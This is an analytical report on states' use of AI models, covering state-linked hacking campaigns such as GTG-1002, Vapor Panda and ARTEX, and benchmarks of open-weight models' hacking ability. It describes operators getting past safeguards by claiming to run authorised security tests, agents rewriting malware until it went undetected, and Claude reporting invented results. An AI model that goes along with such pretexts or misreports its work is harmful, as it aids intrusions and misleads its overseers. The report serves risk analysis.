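Iran's government presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. Officials said it would keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. This would be useful because Iran is under sanctions and its government sometimes cuts the connection itself. The platform was announced as a civilian project, and the presentation did not establish how capable it was or whether the armed forces would use it. An Iranian agency that wanted its own model could also start from an adapted version of Llama, such as Dorna.

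Iran's military announcements mostly concern weapons. In July 2023, for instance, officials said that the Abu Mahdi naval cruise missile used AI to plan its route. The claim does not involve a language model, and officials released little information that outsiders could check. "AI" in such a statement can mean anything from a modern neural network to conventional route-planning software.

North Korea has made similar announcements. In March 2025, state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones equipped with AI. That September, he called developing AI for drones a top priority. The photographs show drones hitting targets, which is enough to call the drones prototypes but doesn't show what the AI contributed.

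In a January 2024 study for 38 North, a website on North Korea, Hyuk Kim described a 2022 North Korean paper on using machine learning in a war game. In February 2025, a state broadcaster showed researchers at Kim Il Sung University with ChatGPT on their screen. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in North Korea, so the university had presumably found a way around that restriction. The broadcast is weak evidence that North Korea has built a military model of its own.

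### How often refusals mattered

The following table grades the main cases. The last column concerns trained refusals, since some builders had other reasons to avoid a developer's service.

| Case | Type of evidence | Part played by removing refusals |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Research paper | None described; the base version of Llama 2 had no refusals |
| PLA requests for translation, analysis and drone control | Tenders | None described, and probably little need |
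| PLA requests for cyber and psychological attack | Tenders | None described, though refusals could interfere |
| Norinco P60 | Prototype | None described |
| Unit 96941's code summaries | Research paper | Secrecy was the stated motive |
| Chinese drone and target recognition | Research papers | Not applicable |
| Surveillance tool that OpenAI described | Prototype, possibly fielded | Unknown |
| V2U drone | Fielded system | Not applicable |
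| CopyCop | Fielded system | The operators chose uncensored models |
| AI in Iranian missiles and North Korean drones | Announcements; the drones are prototypes | Not applicable |

CopyCop, an influence operation with a small staff, is the only case here in which someone is known to have chosen a model without refusals. Most of the military projects add knowledge to a model or fit it onto particular hardware. A chatbot can explain doctrine to officers with its refusals intact, as long as it doesn't decline every question about weapons.

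But the lack of references to refusals is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers who publish want credit for what their model can do, and removing refusals is now so easy that it may not seem worth mentioning. A unit that deliberately built a model for offensive hacking or weapons research would also have good reasons to publish nothing, so outsiders are probably least likely to hear about the projects where refusals matter most.

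## What have state-linked hackers done with AI models?

Hacking operations leave more evidence than military research because they take place on other people's computers, and the victims can hire investigators. Since late 2025, AI developers and security companies have described at least a dozen operations in which state-linked hackers had a model do part of the work. Nobody has shown that any of these groups removed a model's refusals. Several instead lied to the model, usually by claiming to be testing a network's security with its owner's permission.

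State-linked hackers have used AI models for work ranging from answering questions to carrying out most of an attack. For the latter, they use agents, which are software that lets a model run commands and choose its next step based on the results.

### Closed models

GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations in 2025. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

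A human operator first named a target. Software the group had built then divided the attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. These copies mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by likely intelligence value. The operators decided when to begin a break-in, whether to use stolen passwords on more sensitive systems, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a way into a system and exploring it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

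Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. The estimate seems to leave out choosing the targets and building the software, which a less capable group might have found harder than the rest. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

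Anthropic told the affected organisations and the authorities what it had found, but did not publish the evidence that led it to blame the Chinese state. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender complained that the company had made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. Anthropic had logs of Claude's activity, so outsiders have more reason to trust its account of what Claude did than its claim about who was responsible.

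A Russia-linked group appears to have stolen more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls it GTG-20006 but does not name the agency behind it. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. It also says one operator spoke Russian and the targets and methods looked like those of Russian state espionage.

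The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, though some of them may have appeared only in its plans. It copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. In a separate email operation, it took messages from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

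The hackers used AI at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products recognised the hackers' malware and, when one did, rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Spies normally lose time and money when defenders learn to recognise their tools, and automating the rewriting reduces that loss. Anthropic says that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now do this faster than defenders can respond.

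This account has some outside support. In July 2026, Microsoft described one of the group's methods, taking over hotel wifi to infect guests' devices. TrendAI also covered the campaign, but LBC notes that Anthropic was the original source, so TrendAI's coverage is not independent confirmation. TrendAI found no evidence that Russian hackers were running campaigns entirely without human supervision.

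Chinese groups have also used American models on a smaller scale. NDTV reports that a group called Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company and then had Claude Code move through its internal systems. The hackers posed as an engineer running security tests. TeamT5, which described the case, called them Chinese, but NDTV does not report whom they worked for.

A start-up with about ten employees sold hacking software for between $44,500 and $74,000. The security firm CyCraft found thousands of the start-up's screenshots on a public shared drive. The screenshots showed that, during an attack on a Western think tank, the start-up had used ChatGPT to help build a tool for decrypting an employee's stolen Signal messages. Its customers included at least four hacking groups. The activity of one overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government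 backs. A state-linked group can therefore benefit from a closed model without its own account.

North Korea's best-known use of chatbots is closer to job fraud than to hacking. LBC describes operatives who applied for remote jobs with AI-written CVs, changed their faces on camera and used language models to answer technical questions during live interviews. Once hired, they earned money for the regime and could access their employers' code and confidential information. LBC does not name the models, but they were probably ordinary commercial services, since interview questions are unlikely to trigger a refusal.

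The US Justice Department has described a scheme in which North Korean workers got jobs at more than 100 American companies. In at least one case, they got access to sensitive technical information at a defence contractor. TrendAI does not show that AI helped with all of these jobs, and North Korea was placing workers abroad under false identities before chatbots were good enough to help.

The Iranian-linked hackers that LBC describes mostly used AI models for research. CyberAv3ngers, a group that US authorities link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, asked ChatGPT about industrial control equipment, including its default passwords, and about electricity grids and contractors in Jordan. Another Iranian-linked group used Google's Gemini to find email addresses and think of plausible reasons to contact people. LBC does not report a successful break-in by either group.

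### DeepSeek and other open-weight models

Public accounts of attacks that used open-weight models often leave it unclear whether the hackers ran the model themselves or accessed it through its developer's online service.

TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs showing that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government used DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to write exploit code. Another, Teleboyi, apparently used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. NDTV does not report whether any of these attacks succeeded.

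NDTV reports TeamT5's claim that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after adopting AI, but does not define an attack, list the groups or give the dates compared. If the count includes everything from scans to successful break-ins, a doubling does not mean that these groups broke into twice as many organisations.

CrowdStrike published more detail about Vapor Panda, which it calls a "China-nexus" group. That term is looser than "state-sponsored", but CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers also called the group a nation-state actor. On 17 October 2026, Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, an open-source Chinese framework that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. Over 11 days, the group used a single ARTEX server to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies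 and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy.

The number of these attacks that succeeded is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed in its own report that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) cites a figure of about 140, which CrowdStrike gave to the news site CyberScoop. That figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the hackers had got in, so nine is the safer minimum.

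Meyers said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could run more than 1,500. But many of those commands may have achieved nothing, and a human operator still gave instructions at important points.

Some of the group's success also depended on older thefts. Help Net Security describes an attack on a Greek government body in which the operator gave the agent a 2022 file from the organisation's mail server. The file contained authentication keys that nobody appeared to have replaced. The agent used them to read mailboxes, then used another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak, to enter the internal network. Replacing the old keys might have stopped the attack, whichever model the hackers used.

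Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* suggests that the victim was the Greek foreign ministry. The head of Greece's cybersecurity authority has confirmed that a known Chinese group attacked the ministry, but the newspaper itself made the connection to Vapor Panda.

DeepSeek is popular with other ARTEX users too. In an alert of 13 November, the FBI said that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most used. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasons: the models are fairly capable and cheap, and show no visible guardrails when a user describes the work as penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a network. The alert covers a mixture of attackers, so it does not establish which models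 states prefer.

The case with the most targets has no known link to a state. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking operator who tried to attack more than 460 targets, and whose AI agent accidentally exposed the operation by misconfiguring a file server. Unit 42 places the person in Zhuhai, in southern China, and considers them an opportunist. The AI-run attacks indiscriminately targeted systems inside China, which would be unusual for a Chinese intelligence service. But the operator also spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia.

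A search found 25,209 Chinese systems running a particular program. DeepSeek sampled about 100, checked roughly 40 and found three running a vulnerable version, but none of its attempts to break in succeeded. The operator's manual attacks stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The figure of 460 combines both kinds of attack, so it does not show that an AI agent compromised hundreds of systems. Unit 42 argues that the agent came close to succeeding and was stopped by settings that other targets might not have.

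This operator used DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own online service. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek. The case is evidence that a closed model's safeguards can affect which model a hacker chooses, even if the hacker doesn't plan to run one privately.

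### Attacks in which the model is unknown

In the July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems that Dream investigated, the attackers combined two open-source agent frameworks and ran up to eight agents over four days. Lee reports that they mapped 21 systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

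Dream called this the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government, but Anthropic had already listed government agencies among GTG-1002's confirmed victims, so whether it was the first depends on the definition. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an AI agent had been part of an intrusion into government agencies, but it did not say who was responsible or report any disruption. Some press coverage said the attackers were suspected of links to China. That is plausible given the target, but the attribution is weaker than for GTG-1002 or Vapor Panda.

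Microsoft has linked another ARTEX campaign to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the group compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which stores copies of other organisations' data. In several cases, the hackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. The FBI says the compromise opened a way into more than 2,250 customers' systems. ARTEX can work with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many other developers, so the hackers' model can't be identified just from their use of ARTEX.

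ARTEX is also poor evidence of a state link, because many people outside the Chinese government could use it. CrowdStrike thinks an individual in China probably used it against South Korean financial institutions, and Google has seen extortion gangs use it. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* reports that ARTEX was one of the initial signs pointing to China after hackers broke into a system used by the CIA and two other American intelligence bodies. The system held unclassified material, mostly from public sources. Investigators may have better evidence of a Chinese link that they haven't released.

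Kaspersky, a Russian security company, did not link a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America to a known group, although several clues suggested that the attackers spoke Chinese. Help Net Security reports that the attackers carried out the first break-in manually. After installing their AI-directed software, they needed three to four days to take over the accounts that control a whole network.

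Hackers have also used AI against Russian defence companies, according to ThePrint. The security firm Intezer attributes the campaign to a group known as Paper Werewolf or GOFFEE. Many analysts believe the group is pro-Ukrainian, but that does not mean it works for Ukraine's government. American and Israeli companies produced most of the reports on AI-assisted hacking, and they may be less likely to find or publicise operations by their own governments and allies.

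### Why the published cases are a skewed sample

How a case becomes public depends a great deal on the model.

| Operation | Model | Claimed state link | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | Chinese state-sponsored | Anthropic's monitoring |
| GTG-20006 | Claude | Russian, consistent with Midnight Blizzard | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Grimfengxi, Huapi and Teleboyi | DeepSeek, though not certain in every case | Chinese state-affiliated | Scripts and logs that TeamT5 obtained |
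| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model | China-nexus | Transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered |
| Zhuhai operator | DeepSeek | None | Files that the AI agent exposed by accident |
| Attack on Taiwan's government | Unknown | Suspected Chinese | Dream's investigation |
| Storm-0940 | Unnamed | China-aligned | Microsoft's investigation |

Anthropic could find both of its cases in its own records, but the DeepSeek cases became public because investigators obtained the attackers' files. In IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said his team could read the operator's instructions to the models only because of the agent's mistake. Investigators might find no such files from a more careful group.

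The published cases therefore almost certainly understate the use of local models, but nobody knows by how much. The most direct evidence of such use is still Google's discovery of open-weight models on hacked cloud networks. Criminals also appear to hide their use of AI, and state-linked groups have at least as much reason to do so. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that the security company Flashpoint found criminals privately running models without guardrails, and that much of their AI tooling had disappeared from public view.

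Even the cases involving closed models are not a random sample. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and that they "aren't typical misuse". It also sees only what people do with Claude, so it could easily miss a second model that handled another part of the same operation. The person using an account may not be its owner. Amazon described a campaign in which hackers stole the keys to AI accounts and used those accounts to pay for the search for more keys. Amazon had moderate confidence that various China-nexus groups were behind the activity it recorded.

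The companies publishing these reports also have a commercial interest in what they report. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) relays CrowdStrike's recommendation to install monitoring software such as Falcon, which CrowdStrike sells. CrowdStrike also said that Vapor Panda's operator had told the agents to look for computers without Falcon, which may well be true but also promotes the product. Anthropic used the GTG-1002 case to argue that defenders need Claude. The most credible details are often those that make the threat look smaller, such as Claude's invented results and DeepSeek's failed break-ins.

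Figures showing a rise in attacks are harder to interpret than the individual cases. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. This count includes attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not AI contributed to each attack, so it could rise because these groups were already expanding or because more groups had started using AI. TeamT5's doubling has the same problem, because a group with a bigger budget or new orders might both adopt AI and attack more often. Taiwan's count of daily intrusion attempts on government networks rose by only about 10% from 2024 to 2025, but it presumably consists mostly of automated probes and ends before the AI-assisted attacks of 2026.

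Better detection can also look like an increase in attacks. CrowdStrike saw roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in most of October. It publicly described the malicious use of ARTEX on 7 October, so its analysts may have become better at recognising it. A more convincing test would follow groups before and after they adopted AI and compare them with similar groups that had not, but the published figures don't include this comparison.

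There is better evidence that AI speeds up parts of an intrusion. The operators of GTG-1002 reviewed hours of Claude's work in minutes, and Vapor Panda's agents could run dozens of times as many commands as a person. This probably lets a small team try more targets, but the number it breaks into may grow much less. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was still no evidence of hacking with no human involved.

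Hackers also don't seem to need the most capable open-weight model. The FBI's finding about DeepSeek's Flash models fits TeamT5's view that Kimi K3 is too expensive for hackers. But the FBI lists Kimi among the models that ARTEX can use, and the Zhuhai operator had set up access to a Kimi model. Cost would be a much smaller obstacle for a group using stolen accounts or a victim's servers.

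## How capable are open-weight models, and what do they add to what a state can already do?

In hacking tests during 2026, the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. They are nearly as good as closed models at finding software flaws, weaker at turning flaws into working exploits, and weakest in long attacks on whole networks. How much they help a state depends on what its own people can already do.

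### Measuring the gap in months

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind leading closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. The main test had 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally required an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

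AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also seven months older and was never among the best models at hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan.

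AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on these two tests. From its internal tests, it had estimated a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate measures how old a closed model was when an open-weight model caught up with it, so it doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to catch the current leader. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had not matched them.

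Later in July, AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the newest American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so K3 probably did well under half of the work. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

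The institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the final stage, where attackers can run their own code on the target. The American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

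GLM-5.3 came out in August. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and, according to The Straits Times, estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Unlike AISI, CAISI normally calculates a lag by combining results from several benchmarks into one score and comparing that score with the trend for leading American models. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task.

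### GLM-5.3 under closer examination

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the two sets of scenarios were not identical, so the results don't measure the gap between the models exactly.

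The improvement over the previous version, GLM-5.2, is easier to interpret. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 completed none of the scenarios in the same suite. It often scouted the network or made an early break-in, then failed to follow through. Z.ai states in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the newer model, that both versions use the same base model and that all the gains came from later training. A state laboratory could also train the model further, so it may be able to make it more capable than the published version.

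Irregular first saw this kind of progress from a closed model in December 2025, with GPT-5.2. By that measure, GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind, twice the gap CAISI estimated.

Anthropic published its own tests in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). Each model presumably made ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws. The difference of six could easily be chance.

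On a second, internal test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos on 6%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic sells closed models and has campaigned for tighter rules, so it benefits if people conclude that a Chinese open-weight model is dangerous. However, CAISI's estimate also puts GLM-5.3 at roughly the level American models had reached when Mythos Preview came out.

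Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a single exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. The researchers had given it public information about the Chrome flaw, so it didn't have to discover that one. An exploit for known flaws also works only on computers that don't have the fixes installed. In another session, the full model found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

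### The study behind Wired's report

On 9 November Wired reported that a freely available Chinese model had come close to one of OpenAI's restricted ones in a study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes two simulated networks. In one, the model had to break into a company through its public website. In the other, it had to break into one company and use that access to reach another organisation.

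GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme, met about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model met 73%. The difference was larger in the second network, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

Vals AI also publishes a separate ranking, the *CyberBench leaderboard*, which is easy to confuse with the first. Its top model scores 80.4%, Kimi K3 75.2% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 73.7%. But Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scores slightly higher than the listed version of the much larger Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests that the benchmark probably doesn't test the hardest parts of hacking, so the close scores are weak evidence that the gap has nearly closed.

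### Why the scores can't be swapped

Even results from the same benchmark can measure different things. Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, at 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai averages how far the model gets with each flaw, whereas Anthropic's 12% counts only complete exploits. Comparing Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's 14% for Mythos Preview would wrongly suggest that the Chinese model was almost four times better.

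Open-weight models tend to compare better with closed models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. In a November test by the Israeli company A Security, which planted flaws in purpose-built web applications, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that both matched or beat all five closed models tested, from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A model that finds a flaw still has to get past the target's defences and do something useful once inside.

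Memorised code can also inflate these results. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and found that GLM-5.3's memory of the original had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, because the model could compare the two versions. Closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily distort the ranking, but all the models may look better at discovering flaws than they are. A Security avoided the problem by creating new applications for its test.

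The software around a model can matter more than the model itself. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a defended network, each with a computer to attack from but no hacking tools or supporting software. The scores included 80 for Mythos, 38 for Kimi K3, 37 for GLM-5.2 and 36 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13, but it rivalled Mythos when the firm connected it to software that supplied hacking tools and kept it on task. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* notes that the firm has not tested Chinese or open-weight models with such software, and that it published the ranking alongside a defensive product it sells.

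Results also depend on who chooses the tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 looked roughly level with leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but fell behind on a set CAISI had committed to beforehand.

| Tester | Task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2: about level with Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6: four months older |
| AISI and CAISI | 32-step attack on a simulated network | Kimi K3: step 17 on average | Strongest American models: step 28.5 |
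| Irregular | Attack scenarios with several stages | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3: 12% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 14% |
| Z.ai | Average progress on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Vals | Objectives in two simulated networks | A DeepSeek model: 73% | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81% |
| A Security | Finding flaws planted in web applications | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% |
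| Booz Allen | Unaided attack on a defended network | Kimi K3: 38 points | Mythos: 80 points |

### What the gap tells a defender

AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Developers then have to write patches, and every organisation that uses the software has to install them, which can easily take longer than four months.

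A state may not have to wait for an open-weight release. It can misuse a closed model, as Chinese and Russian groups have done with Claude, or persuade a domestic company to share a model before publication. But hackers don't always adopt the best model available, and those in the last section mostly used models cheaper than Kimi K3. The gap therefore predicts poorly when a particular attack will come.

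The tests also leave out much of what makes real networks hard to attack. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders made sure that an attack could succeed. Booz Allen found that nearly every model could spot a deliberately planted flaw. When it gave nine leading models a real, unseen flaw in a large software library, all of them scored zero, although it also reports that Mythos understood that flaw well enough to exploit it.

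The gap may already be irrelevant for a poorly protected organisation. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only once in ten tries, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are also cheap, as AISI estimates that a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

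### What a model adds to a state's hackers

Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what the same actor could do without it. A state already has hackers, contractors, exploits it has bought or developed, and closed models whose safeguards its hackers can bypass with deceptive prompts. China also has a legal advantage because, since 2021, it has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within two days.

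The published gap probably overstates how much better closed models are for an attacker. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their filters off to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get them with the filters on. The simple techniques Anthropic tried for getting around safeguards worked on GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time and never on the protected Claude models. More patient deception can still get past safeguards, as the GTG-1002 hackers showed in 2025. For tasks that the filters do block, a slightly weaker model that will do them is more useful to an attacker.

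A skilled service mainly gains speed and volume from AI. The best evidence comes from GTG-1002, Vapor Panda and the Russian group GTG-20006, whose hackers were already competent and used AI to do familiar work faster. In each case, people still chose the targets or directed the attack. These groups could have done most of the same work without AI, but more slowly or against fewer victims.

That can still be a large gain. A service with a few hundred good hackers has to ignore many targets that would be worth a little effort but not a month's work. Exploits for known flaws that take little effort to build would let it attack those targets without using up its rarer exploits for flaws that nobody else knows about. Its analysts would have more stolen material than they could read, and a model can help them get through it. An open-weight model adds more privacy than ability here, because the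 hackers in at least two of these cases had managed to use a stronger closed model.

A weaker service might gain skills it doesn't have, but the evidence comes mostly from laboratories. Booz Allen's test suggests that good software can make up for a weak model, and the ARTEX framework is freely available. A small service could combine it with GLM-5.3 to get a system that plans an intrusion, writes exploits and repairs its own scripts. The service might not need anyone who could do all of this by hand.

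Real operations show less added capability. A search engine could probably have answered much of what the Iranian-linked hackers asked ChatGPT. AI gave North Korean job applicants knowledge they lacked, but it helped them get hired rather than break into systems. The case of the operator in Zhuhai, who has no known link to a state, may be the most informative because only the manual attacks succeeded.

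North Korea has little computing power, but the Bybit theft suggests that its best hackers are comparable to those in other states' skilled services. Its other units may be much less capable. A fairer test of what these models add would compare a service's junior hackers who were given an open-weight model with similar colleagues who had none. There seems to be no public study of this kind.

### Biological and chemical weapons

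AISI warns that its hacking results can't be applied to other abilities, and making biological or chemical weapons is very different from hacking. A hacker can often tell within seconds whether code runs, and a model can easily try again. Someone making a weapon of this kind needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a failed experiment can take weeks or injure the people doing it.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by late 2025 AI models outperformed experts with PhDs on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, on writing laboratory procedures, and on working out why an experiment had failed. Open-weight models such as gpt-oss and Kimi K2 were also close to expert level on OpenAI's written troubleshooting test. It is harder to establish whether this knowledge leads to success in the lab.

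In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models helped 153 novices complete laboratory tasks modelled on those needed to build a virus. About 5% of the people with AI (roughly four people) completed the central set of tasks, compared with about 7% (roughly five) of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people completing the tasks, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also used models from mid-2025.

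The result is reassuring about novices, at least with those models, but a state programme employs trained scientists. They may gain less than novices because they already know most of what a model could provide, or more because they can recognise a good suggestion and have the skill to carry it out. We can't determine from the trial which effect is larger.

Some states may already have such programmes. In its April 2024 report on arms control compliance, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. It also judged that Iran had not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and had concerns about whether China had ended the programme the US believes it once ran. All four governments deny having biological weapons, and outsiders can't check the intelligence behind the assessment. If the assessment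 is right, any help from an open-weight model would go to organisations that have worked on these weapons for years. There seems to be no public official estimate of how much AI has contributed to any of these programmes.

Chemical weapons are older and easier for a state to make. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients in 2013. Malaysian authorities found that the nerve agent VX killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother in 2017, and Britain blamed Russia for using another nerve agent, Novichok, in Salisbury in 2018. These all happened before chatbots could give useful advice about chemistry. A model might help such a programme find substitutes for restricted ingredients or solve production problems, but the state would still need a factory.

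A model may add the most for a state that is starting a programme or wants to keep one very small. Every specialist the state recruits is another person who could reveal the programme, and a model could fill some gaps in a small team's knowledge. An open-weight model would also have its greatest advantage over a closed one in this case, because no developer would see the team's questions.

Nobody has published a trial in which professional scientists used a model with its refusals removed, let alone one fine-tuned on a weapons programme's own records. A government could run such a trial with its own scientists. It would need tasks that are close enough to weapons work to be informative but still safe and legal, and it would probably keep the results secret.

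## How do governments and analysts judge the risk, and where do they disagree?

Few people deny that a state can download a capable model, remove its refusals and use it in secret. They disagree about how much harm this adds, which states matter most, and whether the benefits of public model weights to everyone else outweigh the harm. The US government studied these questions at length in 2024 and decided that it did not know enough to restrict public weights.

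### Why the United States chose to wait

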